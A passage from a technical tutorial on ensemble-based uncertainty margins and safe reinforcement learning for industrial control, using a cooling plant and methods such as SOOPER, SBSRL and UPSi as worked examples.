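Here F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with M − 1 degrees of freedom, and σ is the sample standard deviation, with M − 1 in the denominator. The t distribution accounts for the imprecision of estimating both μ and σ from only a few members. The table also covers three independent constraints, all at their boundaries.

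| Ensemble | Safe with k = 1, one constraint | Safe with k = 1, all three | k for 95%, one constraint | k for 95%, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution known exactly | 84% | 60% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Ten members | 82% | 55% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Five members | 79% | 50% | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Dividing by M, as in the cooling example, lowers the 82% to 81% and the 79% to 77%.

Most actions are away from the boundary. Action A's mean, for instance, is more than three ensemble standard deviations below the limit. But low-cost actions often lie close to a limit, and even a 5% risk at each of 288 daily decisions would mean about 14 breaches a day.

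If the constraints are not independent, engineers can divide the permitted risk between them, which works however the errors are related. Giving each of three constraints a third of 5% requires k = 2.13 under a known normal distribution, almost the same as for independent constraints. The cooling plant's 24 constraints require k of about 2.9.

Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the price of safety is much higher. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation:

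$$\Pr(Y\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2},\qquad\text{so a risk of at most }\varepsilon\text{ requires}\quad k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Limiting the risk to 5% requires a k of about 4.4, while k = 1 only limits it to 50%. At k = 4.4, none of the four cooling actions would pass. Tangri and Calliess apply the inequality to the total cost of an episode, whose mean and variance they estimate from complete runs. The inequality gives no guarantee for an ensemble whose σ is too small, because the true standard deviation of the error is then unknown. This is a good reason to set k from held-out errors, as conformal prediction does, and to use these formulas only as a lower limit on k.

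### When single readings matter

σ leaves out sensor noise, so the margin should include it if the limit applies to each reading, but not if the limit applies to the water's true temperature.

Suppose the highest reading comes from three measurements, each with independent noise of 0.5°F. On average, noise raises the highest of the three by about 0.42°F. The networks learn this shift because they train on the highest reading, so μ already includes it. The shift varies, however, with a standard deviation of about 0.37°F, and σ does not include that variation. For action B the full uncertainty is

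$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.37^2}\approx0.48$$

With k = 1, B comes to 45.08°F and fails, although it passed when the margin was 0.3°F. The controller would choose A instead, with a predicted power use of 15 kW.

If only the true temperature matters, the margin should not include the noise. Even without it, the check is slightly too cautious because μ includes the 0.42°F shift. Engineers could reduce the shift by averaging neighbouring readings before taking the maximum.

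### Why the chosen action is riskier than the others

The controller picks the cheapest action that passes the check, and in a cooling plant warmer water tends to be cheaper. It therefore often picks an action that would make the water too warm but passed because the predicted temperature was too low.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true temperatures of the candidates lie evenly between 43 and 47°F, the temperature predictions have independent normal errors of 0.3°F, and σ is correctly 0.3. Suppose also that warmer water always means less power and that the power predictions are accurate. The proportion of candidates that are too warm but pass is

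$$q=\frac{0.3}{4}\bigl[\varphi(k)-k\,\Phi(-k)\bigr]$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The cheapest action that passes is also the warmest, so the controller breaks the limit whenever at least one overly warm candidate gets through. With N candidates, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| k | Random action that passed | Cheapest of 10 candidates | Cheapest of 100 | Cheapest of 1,000 |
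|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 6% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

Relying on the same check with k = 1 does almost no harm when the action is chosen at random, but the check is nearly useless when the action is the best-scoring of a thousand candidates. In this example, raising k by one roughly offsets a tenfold increase in the number of candidates searched.

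Part of the increase comes from choosing actions close to the limit. If power depended on the predicted temperature instead of the true one, a large search would choose an action at the boundary, which breaks the limit about 16% of the time. The rest comes from prediction errors that make actions look safer than they are. The example exaggerates this second part, because real candidates share many of their errors.

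The equivalent effect on predicted value is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to Smith and Winkler in 2006. It can occur even when a model is very accurate on its training data.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on learned constraints in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. Their three test problems were a methane reactor with a minimum output, the Williams–Otto chemical plant with a minimum product flow, and the Hanoi water network with a minimum pressure at every junction. They set a conformal margin to cover 90% of random inputs, and it covered 89% to 94%. An optimiser then looked for the best design or operating point under many objectives. Without the margin, its choices broke the true constraint in 49%, 37% and 51% of cases on the three problems.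 With the margin, the figures were 49%, 35% and 49%.

To separate the two causes, Thind and colleagues looked for random points as close to the boundary as each optimised choice on the two chemical problems. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimiser's choices less often than these points, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered only 17% of the choices. Being near the boundary therefore explains only part of the loss of coverage.

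They also prove that coverage at random inputs does not bound the risk of the chosen action. In a version of their example, two settings x and y lie between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is x + y ≤ 1. The model ignores x and has learned only y ≤ 1. A 90% margin tightens this to y ≤ 0.1. If energy use is lowest at high values of both settings, the optimiser chooses x = 1 and y = 0.1 and breaks the constraint every time. With a 99% margin, it chooses x = 1 and y = 0.01, which still breaks the constraint. This model has the same fault as the early cooling networks, which ignored the action.

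### Making the check fit the chosen actions

Raising k helps if σ is large where the model is wrong. Thind and colleagues compared several kinds of margin after adjusting each to give up the same amount of the objective. The table shows how often the chosen action broke the constraint with a quarter of the budget and with the full budget.

| Margin | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
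|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to a network's estimate of the error | 48% → 33% | 36% → 34% | 42% → 44% |
| The same everywhere | 44% → 26% | 34% → 20% | 41% → 22% |
| An ensemble version of the first method | 47% → 27% | 34% → 20% | 43% → 7% |
| Fitted to errors at the chosen actions | 42% → 7% | 18% → 8% | 35% → 10% |

On two of the problems, the margin in the first row quadrupled the cost and barely improved safety. Its uncertainty estimate came from a network trained to predict the size of the error, not from ensemble spread, but a kσ margin could have the same problem. If σ is small where the optimiser finds favourable errors, increasing k mostly tightens the check elsewhere.

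The last row shows the method Thind and colleagues propose. Extra data alone doesn't explain its advantage. When they retrained the error network in the first row on the same additional points, the network's full-budget rates were still 12%, 23% and 43%.

Another remedy is to accept an action only if every member predicts that it satisfies the constraint, which means comparing the highest prediction with the limit. If the true value behaves like one more member's prediction, it is equally likely to have any of the M + 1 ranks, so it stays below the highest prediction with probability M/(M + 1). For an action whose highest prediction is at the limit, that probability is 91% with ten members and 80% with four, and reaching 95% takes 19. This calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. The method is simple, but one badly trained member can cause good actions to be rejected, and a large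 search can still find actions for which every member's prediction is too low.

The most direct remedy is to test the complete controller on the actions it chooses. Thind and colleagues fix a margin, run the optimiser on 300 new objectives, and certify the margin only if they count at most 19 violations. This gives 95% confidence that, of the 40 margins they tested, they certified none with a true violation rate above 12%. They checked 22 certified margins again on new objectives, and the highest violation rate was 5%. Eight rejected margins had rates between 13% and 20%. The drawback is that choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs.

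A working plant produces this kind of evidence anyway, because it records the outcome of every action. If 59 independent days pass without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the risk per day is below 5%. They have to restart the count whenever the controller changes, and the count provides no evidence about weather that did not occur in those 59 days.

### Ensembles of cost critics

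Safe reinforcement learning often sets a limit on the total cost of an episode, such as the number of collisions, instead of on a reading. A *cost critic* predicts this long-run cost, and an ensemble of cost critics allows the same check.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a pessimistic cost estimate, μ + kσ, with the budget to guide training rather than to reject single actions. Training improves the reward when the estimate is well below the budget, reduces the cost when it is well above, and combines the two aims when it is near the budget. On four simulated robots with speed limits, the method was the only one of seven that stayed within the budget every time. The experiments varied the budget and how closely the policy had to follow the logged behaviour, but not k, so they don't show how much the ensemble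 contributed.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (2024), trained a hopping robot to maximise predicted reward minus a weight times predicted cost. The critics overestimated cost at some weights and underestimated it at others. A high weight pushes the policy towards actions with low predicted costs, including those whose costs are underestimated. Taking the lowest, highest or average of two critics' predictions did not work at every weight. The researchers instead average only the highest or only the lowest predictions of a larger ensemble, and adjust how many they leave out by comparing predictions with costs measured in test runs. Like adaptive conformal inference, this method uses observed errors to adjust how pessimistic the predictions are.

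Kwon and colleagues use the highest prediction of four cost critics. After a short adaptation period, their filter lowered or matched the average cost of an unfiltered policy in all five tests and raised the return in four. But using the highest prediction was not always more cautious than using the average. They measured how often the predicted cost of an action was at least the next step's cost plus the predicted cost from there on. For a simulated car, this was true 79% of the time with the average and 90% with the highest prediction. For a simpler robot, it fell from 93% to 90%, probably because taking the highest prediction also raises the cost predicted for later steps.

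Their filter also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing, which removes some of the caution. Anyone copying such a design should check the complete rule, because the number of critics alone doesn't determine how strict it is. Wendl and colleagues' controller also counts the cost already incurred in the episode when deciding whether to switch to its safe fallback.

### When the check rejects too much

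More caution doesn't always make a controller safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that raising predicted costs everywhere flattens the differences between actions, so the policy can't learn which actions are safer. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, a critic that did this led to a higher average cost than an ordinary one (3.9 against 3.2) and a lower reward (−1.5 against 2.0). Their own critic, which raises costs mainly where uncertainty is high and the predicted cost is above average, led to a cost of 3.2 and a reward of 3.9. The results varied a lot between episodes, and this critic measures uncertainty by how strongly a record would change it, not by ensemble spread. But the principle of widening margins only where needed also applies to σ.

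A wide margin on the constraint prediction may not protect against errors in the model that predicts the state, so that model needs its own check. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), errors in the predicted distance to obstacles and boundaries made a planner too cautious. When the distances were exact but the dynamics model had the speed wrong by 80%, the planner broke every constraint several times.

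In the cooling plant, the clearest sign that the check is too cautious is that it rejects every action, although contradictory limits can also cause this. To tell which is the cause, engineers can rerun the check with k = 0, which removes the uncertainty margins. If some actions then pass, the margins were the cause. If none pass, either the limits contradict each other or the plant is already in a state where no available action can meet them. Engineers can also run the check on actions that the old rules took without causing a violation. If it rejects many of them, k is probably too large for those conditions.

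If no candidate passes the check, the controller must still act. Kwon and colleagues then take the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, but that choice again favours predictions that are too low. In their tests on two running robots, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 32 raised both return and cost under the hard filter, which picks at random from the candidates that pass rather than choosing the one with the lowest predicted cost. This is probably because a larger set more often contains an action that passes, so the controller uses the low-cost fallback less often.

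Tangri and Calliess use a ranked procedure when no change to their policy meets the constraint. If they can't bring the average cost within the limit, they reduce it as far as possible. If only the margin is the problem, they keep the average within the limit and restore as much of the margin as they can. For single actions, the equivalent rule would choose A from the four cooling actions at k = 4.4, because all four means are below 45°F and, with the margin included, A exceeds the limit by the least, about 0.3°F. This is reasonable for a controller without a trusted backup, but a plant with working rules should return to them.

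Falling back to the old rules can also prolong the problem. If no action passes on most hot afternoons, the old rules run the plant then, the log gains no new actions for that weather, and σ stays large. Action C, for example, passes with k = 1 once its spread falls from 0.5 to 0.2°F. If the spread shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of relevant records, that might take about six times as many records.

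In simulation, the kind of optimism about cost that McCarthy and colleagues use can break this cycle. On a live plant, it is safer for an engineer to move a setting part of the way from B towards C, wait until σ has fallen, and then move it further. If every intermediate step also fails the check, a supervised trial in mild weather with an operator ready to intervene can supply the missing records, provided the equipment responds similarly in the heat.

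### A separate k for each constraint

The cooling controller used k = 1 for every constraint. A single value is simple, but it doesn't account for differences between constraints. The ensemble may underestimate its errors for temperature and overestimate them for flow. Breaking one limit may damage equipment, while breaking another only makes a room slightly warm. A wide margin on the water temperature also uses extra power at almost every step, whereas one on a flow rate that rarely comes near its limit uses little or none.

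Engineers can use these differences when they divide the permitted risk among constraints. Suppose three constraints share a total risk of 5%, their errors are normal, and only the temperature margin uses much power. An equal division gives k = 2.13 for each. Allowing 4% for temperature and 0.5% for each of the others gives k = 1.75 for temperature and 2.58 for the others. With σ = 0.3, the temperature margin falls from 0.64 to 0.53°F, while the total risk limit stays at 5%. The unequal division is acceptable only if breaching the temperature constraint does no more harm than breaching the others.

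The same idea works when the errors are not normally distributed. The engineers choose relative weights w for the constraints, such as 1 for temperature and 1.5 for the other two. On each held-out day, they divide every constraint's error by wσ, counting errors towards the limit as positive, and keep the largest result. They apply the conformal formula to these daily values to get one number, then multiply it by each constraint's weight to get that constraint's k. Because each daily value is the largest across the constraints, the result covers all three together, even if they tend to fail at the same time. As with a single k, the engineers need to repeat the measurement once the new multipliers are in place.

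## Keeping constraints over many steps while the model is still learning

An action can pass the constraint check and still make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose two chillers are running at two in the afternoon, and the check allows one to be turned off because the water would stay at 44°F for the next 15 minutes. By three o'clock the load exceeds the remaining chiller's capacity, but the other one has to stay off until four. No candidate action now meets the limit, and returning to the old rules doesn't help, because they can't restart the chiller either. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by writing separate rules for the number of chillers. A controller that has to learn such decisions needs a check that covers a longer period.

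*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *viability kernel* for the states from which at least one policy can, with high probability, avoid failure for a given number of steps. Shortly before three o'clock the plant is still below 45°F but already outside the kernel. A check over many steps has to keep the system inside the kernel, which is smaller than the set of states within the limits.

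Looking further ahead also lets errors build up, because each prediction starts from the last one. If every step adds an error of at most e, and the system multiplies any existing deviation by F, the largest possible error r grows as

$$r_{n+1}=F\,r_n+e$$

With e = 0.1 and F = 1.1, the error can reach 1.6 after ten steps. With F = 0.8, as when a feedback controller keeps correcting deviations, the error stays below 0.5.

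### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Most methods for learning safely over many steps are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. The mean and spread of a dynamics model define a set 𝓕 of *plausible models*, which contains every function whose predictions stay within kσ of the mean for all states and actions. Let J_r(π, f) and J_c(π, f) be the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy π if the true dynamics are f. With a cost budget d, the ideal controller solves

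$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F} J_r(\pi,f)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{f\in\mathcal F} J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

The two inner maximisations can pick different models, so the controller estimates reward with the most favourable plausible model and cost with the least favourable. If the reward estimate is wrong, the controller may perform poorly for one episode, but it collects data from that episode.

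This approach assumes that the starting policy is already safe, since there are no data yet to show that any other policy is. It also assumes that the true dynamics belong to 𝓕. Otherwise, a policy can be safe under every plausible model and still fail on the real machine.

Exploration here must also enlarge the set of policies known to be safe. The best policy may be safe but look unsafe under some plausible model, and the controller can't use it until data rule that model out. Those data may come from policies with low rewards. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that optimism about reward is not enough, because it gives no reason to try a low-reward policy just to learn which others are safe. If the safe policies form separate regions, the controller may never reach the best one, since every path to it passes through policies that break the constraint.

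The budget usually applies to the average cost per episode. With d = 15, a policy that has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth is within the budget, because its average is 10. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states this limitation explicitly. Engineers could apply such a method to the 45°F limit by assigning a cost of 1 to each reading above it and choosing a very small d, but they would still control only the average number of breaches.

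### Exploring first, inside a safe set

ActSafe separates exploration from the task:

1. Fit a dynamics model to all the data so far.
2. Among the policies whose worst-case cost is within d, find the one with the largest total σ along its predicted path.
3. Run that policy for one episode and add the data.
4. After a set number of episodes, maximise the reward instead of σ, under the same constraint.

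As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the cost constraint. The final policy is within ε of the best one the controller could reach by safe steps. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with normally distributed noise, a non-empty set of safe starting policies, and a Gaussian process whose kernel and complexity bound suit the true system. The required number of exploratory episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling T multiplies the number by at least 64. The theorem is useful for showing that the design can work, but not for planning a trial.

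Finding the worst plausible model exactly is impractical, so As and colleagues approximate it in their experiments. With a Gaussian process, they simulate a plan many times with random draws from the model and keep the highest cost. With neural networks, they add λσ to the predicted cost of each step, where σ is the disagreement of an ensemble and λ is tuned by hand.

In the Gaussian-process tests, the controller had ten episodes to learn the dynamics of a pendulum with a speed limit, and of a pole on a cart that had to stay near the centre. It broke neither constraint. A version that planned with the mean alone broke them, as did OPAX, a method that explores without constraints, but both ended with somewhat higher rewards.

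The neural version controlled simulated robots from camera images, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. An untrained network has no information about danger, so the robot first collected data for 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, and violations in this period did not count. Afterwards, it broke the budget far less than three other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Part of this safety came from the optimiser, which uses a barrier that penalises policies as they approach the limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with a more common method, the robot exceeded its budget again, even with the same warm-up data.

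Constraints don't always slow exploration. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough in a million exploratory steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX also spent time on dangerous states that a safe solution never visits.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

ActSafe can perform very badly while it explores, and it first has to train a policy unrelated to the task. Wendl and colleagues avoid both problems with SOOPER, an algorithm that relies on a complete safe policy from the start. This *prior policy* may come from a simulator or recorded data, and it can be slow or wasteful as long as it is safe.

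Before each action, SOOPER predicts what the rest of the episode would cost if the prior policy took over straight afterwards. The learned policy may act only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_{\text{prior}}(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far. Q_prior is the predicted cost of taking action a_t and then following the prior policy, with λσ added at every step. If the inequality fails, the prior policy acts instead.

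For example, suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discount. The episode has used 4 so far, and after the proposed action the prior policy would need another 3, plus 2 for uncertainty. The sum is 9, so the learned policy acts. Later, the episode has used 5 and the remaining estimate, including uncertainty, is 6. The sum is now 11, so the prior policy takes over. If the estimates are right, each accepted action leaves a known way to finish within the budget, so the controller avoids the dead end in the chiller example.

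The learned policy trains inside the dynamics model, where an imagined episode ends as soon as the rule would hand control to the prior policy. The learned policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid handovers only when it can do better itself. Without these endings, training did not account for handovers, and costs stayed high on two tasks. SOOPER also adds σ to the reward, which both encourages exploration and enlarges the safe set.

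Under assumptions like those for ActSafe, the constraint holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike ActSafe's guarantees, the proof also bounds the total shortfall in reward over all episodes, so performance can't stay poor throughout learning.

All the main experiments used neural ensembles. On five simulated tasks, the prior policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. SOOPER was the only method in the comparison that met the constraint on all five. Wendl and colleagues also used it to steer a radio-controlled race car round three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five repetitions, the car met the constraint and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. It also met the constraint when the prior policy came from roughly ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

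The prior policy helps with the task as well as with safety. When a simulated robot had to reach a smaller target than before, a handwritten braking rule kept it safe, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with the old policy as a prior. Versions that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

### Requiring the constraint to hold in every sampled model

Adding λσ to the cost of every step can be needlessly strict, because such penalties add up faster than the uncertainty in the total. Vignola and colleagues instead draw M complete dynamics functions and require the policy to be safe in each. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

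1. Draw M functions from a Gaussian process that represents what is known before learning.
2. Before each episode, clip every function so that it stays within μ ± kσ of the current model.
3. Find the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, subject to two constraints. Its cost must be at most d − Δ in every sampled function, and the total σ along its path must reach a threshold.
4. Run the policy and add the data.
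5. When no safe policy reaches the threshold, drop that requirement and return the safe policy with the highest reward.

The threshold replaces the exploration bonus. If the most rewarding policy already visits enough uncertain states, the threshold has no effect, and nobody has to weigh information against reward. The program can stop when no safe policy reaches the threshold, because the model is then accurate for all safe policies.

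The safety proof requires one of the M sampled functions to be within a small distance ζ of the true function everywhere. A policy that is safe under all M functions is then safe under that one, and the margin Δ covers the difference between that function and the true one. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode meets the cost constraint, and the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach.

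Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, using 30 samples. Over five repetitions, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the constraint only in the mean model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing the reward.

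These tests used a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover. Each simulated step drew its error independently, whereas a complete function has the same error every time the same situation recurs. Independent errors partly cancel. In the earlier drift example, an uncertainty of 0.01 per step added up to 1 after 100 steps, but it would reach only 0.1 if the program redrew the drift at each step. In a separate comparison, neither the shortcut nor the method from the proof produced any violations, so the shortcut caused no visible harm on these tasks. It could cause more harm on a task where a small constant error matters over a long time.

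The race car needed an ensemble because its controller works with 45 numbers, including recent measurements that compensate for delays. Vignola and colleagues trained five networks on 25,000 recorded steps and let each network continue from its own predictions. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and a cost function estimated it separately for each network. The budget of 15 allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes and three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget. The version that started from the same data and networks but checked only the mean cost had higher costs during training.

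The cooling tests lacked that comparison because nobody ran the controller with k = 0. The comparison is fairly good evidence that ensemble disagreement can make learning safer, although three repetitions on one car are few. Simulations add to this evidence, since SBSRL always met the constraint and earned more reward than SOOPER on five tasks, with 25 runs each. The same group at ETH Zurich developed ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, so an independent comparison would be useful.

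Five networks provide limited protection in theory, because the M/(M + 1) rule for the highest prediction gives only 83%. In the cart-pole simulation, however, five networks were enough to avoid violations. Larger ensembles kept the system further from the limit but slightly reduced the reward.

### Staying where the ensemble agrees

A budget for average cost does not suit a limit that the system should never break. A *predictive safety filter* instead plans several steps ahead, checks every predicted state, and changes the learned policy's action only when needed to keep those states within the limit.

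Gronauer and others published such a filter with an ensemble in 2024, called ensemble safety certification or XMPSC. It did not prevent the planner from using predictions in regions where the members disagreed, so a plan could look safe because the model was wrong. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add that restriction in a filter called UPSi:

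1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. Around the plan's predicted path, it calculates a *reachable set* for each step, which should contain every state that noise could produce.
4. Every reachable set has to respect the limits and lie in the region where the model is trusted. The last one also has to lie in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
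5. The filter carries out the first action of the plan, and the process starts again.

The terminal set rules out plans that end in a state from which the controller can't avoid violating a constraint. In the chiller example, the plan would have to end in a state from which the old rules could always keep the water below 45°F.

UPSi uses the two parts of the ensemble's uncertainty for different purposes. For a single predicted quantity with noise variance v, the model is trusted where

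$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\ge\xi$$

In the cooling example with v = 0.25, this ratio is 0.93 for the familiar action and 0.08 for the unfamiliar one, so a threshold ξ of 0.9 accepts only the familiar action. The width of the reachable sets depends only on the noise, not on σ, so they could omit up to half of the total variance with ξ = 0.5 and up to a tenth with ξ = 0.9. A high threshold is therefore safer, but it keeps the controller in a smaller region at first.

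The test also depends on a good estimate of the noise. If v is far too small, as it was for the walking robot, even slight disagreement makes the model look untrustworthy and the filter finds hardly any plans.

In one dimension, the half-width of the reachable set follows the formula for r above, plus a term for the error of approximating a curved function by a straight line. The filter can plan with a feedback controller that reduces F, which keeps the sets small. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the sets contain every possible state if, within the trusted region, the average prediction is correct and the networks never underestimate the noise. The proof also requires bounded noise and a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can curve.

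They tested this in 100,000 simulations of a cart-pole system. Every simulated path stayed inside the predicted sets, but the researchers supplied the constants, which an engineer usually wouldn't know. For the learning experiments, they simplified the method by leaving out the feedback controller, replacing the guaranteed sets with approximate ones, and allowing the filter to relax its constraints when it found no plan. They say these changes break the guarantees. Over eight repetitions on a pendulum, a cart-pole system and a simulated drone with 12 state variables, UPSi had fewer violations than XMPSC and about the same final reward as learning without a filter. The improvement was larger for the cart-pole system and the drone. Solving the planning problem still takes too long for real-time use.

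Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, trains a filter in advance instead of searching for a plan at every step. It counts leaving the trusted region as a failure, just like falling over. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each imagined step that is both safe and trusted. Any other step brings a large penalty and ends the episode. A small penalty also discourages the filter from ruling out more actions than necessary. As new data enlarge the trusted region, a retrained filter can allow more actions.

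The filter's value function gives a lower limit on the expected time to failure. With a discount of 0.99, a value of 90 out of 100 implies an average of at least 298 steps inside the safe and trusted region. This limit holds for the learned model, and for the real system only as far as the model is accurate. On a cart-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods for safe learning. It needs only some initial data and a definition of failure, which makes it easier to set up than UPSi.

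### From Gaussian-process proofs to neural ensembles

None of the safety proofs covers the neural controller in the corresponding experiments.

| Design | Model in the proof | Model in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Gaussian process | Gaussian process for pendulum and cart-pole, ensemble for camera images |
| SOOPER | Gaussian process | Ensemble |
| SBSRL | Gaussian process | Gaussian process for pendulum and cart-pole, ensemble for the race car and larger simulations |
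| UPSi | Ensemble, assumed correct where its members agree | Ensemble, with a simplified filter |

The main loss is the guarantee that 𝓕 contains the truth. For a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, there is a formula for a k that makes the intervals hold everywhere at once, with high probability:

$$k=B+\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma+1+\ln\frac{D}{\delta}\right)}$$

B bounds the complexity of the true function, Γ measures how much the data could reveal about it, and D is the number of state variables. With B = 1, Γ = 10, D = 4 and δ = 0.05, k is about 6.5. No comparable formula exists for an ensemble, whose spread may be too large or too small by any factor. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble spread reliable in their experiments, but that result covers only their tasks. Rescaling σ on held-out data helps but does not restore the proof, which requires the intervals to hold for every state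 and action, including those without data.

The proofs also assume that uncertainty never grows as data is added. This holds for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, whose σ doesn't rise anywhere, so a policy that was safe under every plausible model remains safe. But the members of an ensemble retrained daily can disagree more about an action than they did the day before, so a policy that passed the check one day may fail it the next.

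Engineers could not use the constants in the proofs even if they had a Gaussian process. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount of 0.99, seven state variables, noise of 0.1 and k = 2, the λ in SOOPER's safety theorem is about 7,200. A σ of 0.01 would add 72 to the predicted cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1, so the prior policy would remain in control almost all the time.

SBSRL has a similar problem with the number of samples. For an episode of 100 steps with four state variables, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step, and a starting policy that is 1 below the budget, one sampled function has to be within 0.000005 of the truth. Even if a random function had a 13.5% chance of staying that close to the prior mean in each variable, which is a very generous assumption, the proof would require about 66,000 samples with B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The experiments used 30 with the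 Gaussian process and five with the ensemble. Vignola and colleagues call their neural version a heuristic that the theorems don't cover.

UPSi's proof covers ensembles, but it assumes that the average prediction is right wherever the members agree, which is the hardest part to establish. The walking robot's simulator did not meet that condition, since even after one step its error was far larger than the spread implied.

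The theorems are most useful for deciding how to structure a controller. They show why it needs a safe starting policy, why it should explore to learn about the constraint as well as the reward, and why each action it accepts should leave a safe way to continue. Measurements on the actual system should determine how large the margins are.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Computing cost | Conservatism | Prior knowledge needed |
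|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Moderate, with separate training for exploration and for the task | High, with a penalty at every step and no pursuit of reward at first | A safe starting policy, or a warm-up period in which violations are acceptable |
| SOOPER | Close to ordinary model-based learning | Moderate, depending on how good the prior policy is | A complete policy that is already safe |
| SBSRL | Grows with the number of sampled models | Lower, because each model has to be consistent over the whole episode | Enough data to calibrate the model, and a policy that is safe in all samples |
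| UPSi | High, with a planning problem at every step | High at first, easing as the trusted region grows | A controller that keeps the system in a known safe set, and bounds on noise and curvature |
| Dyna-SAuR | High in training, low in use | High at first, easing as the trusted region grows | Initial data and a definition of failure |

For a plant that already has trusted rules, SOOPER's hand-over test is the easiest to adopt. The cooling networks are already close to providing it, because they predict what happens if the plant takes one action and then returns to the policy that produced the logs. If engineers trained such networks on records from the old rules, with a horizon of a little over two hours, each member would predict the highest temperature if the old rules took over immediately after the proposed action. The controller could then apply the usual check, μ + kσ ≤ u, to those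 predictions.

At two o'clock in the chiller example, the ensemble members would probably predict a breach if the records contained similar afternoons with one chiller off. If the old rules had never turned a chiller off in such weather, the members should disagree and the check should reject the action. The networks would need the old records for this, which Luo and colleagues stopped using because the actions in them varied too little. Engineers could train one ensemble on the new controller's data to compare energy use, and another on the old rules' data to check whether those rules can still recover.

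## Distribution shift and networks that agree on a wrong answer

Checking whether the old rules could recover protects the plant only if the ensemble members disagree when their predictions are wrong. But they can agree on a wrong prediction, and then increasing k helps little. Whether σ gives any warning depends on what has changed since the plant produced the training data.

### Three kinds of shift

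| Shift | Example at the cooling plant | What σ can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | A heatwave hotter than any day in the log | It usually rises, although all members may extend the same wrong trend |
| Unfamiliar actions found by the search | A combination of pump and valve settings that no controller has tried | It often rises, but the search favours the exceptions |
| A changed plant or sensor | Dirt in a chiller, or a recalibrated thermometer | Nothing, if the readings look normal |

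Unfamiliar states and actions change the networks' inputs, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. A changed plant produces a different outcome from the same inputs. σ depends only on the inputs and the trained weights, so it stays the same if the plant changes but the inputs don't.

σ is a weaker safeguard for unfamiliar actions than for unfamiliar states. A heatwave arrives whatever errors the networks make, whereas the search favours actions with flattering errors and a σ that is too small.

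### A fault that leaves the readings normal

Suppose dirt has reduced a chiller's capacity. At light load the chiller still cools the water properly, so all 50 sensor readings look normal. The controller considers an action that would increase the chiller's load. The ensemble predicts a water temperature of 44.0 ± 0.14°F, the same as it would have before the fault, but the water would reach 45.5°F.

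The action passes the constraint check at 44.14°F with k = 1 and at 44.44°F with k = 3.1. The controller would reject it only with k above 7, but would then also reject action A from the four-action example, which was safe at 44.0 ± 0.3°F, so raising k is not a practical defence.

Retraining corrects the prediction slowly. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that the log holds 10,000 records of this situation from before the fault and gains 288 a day. Networks that can't tell the old records from the new ones learn the average, so after n new records they predict

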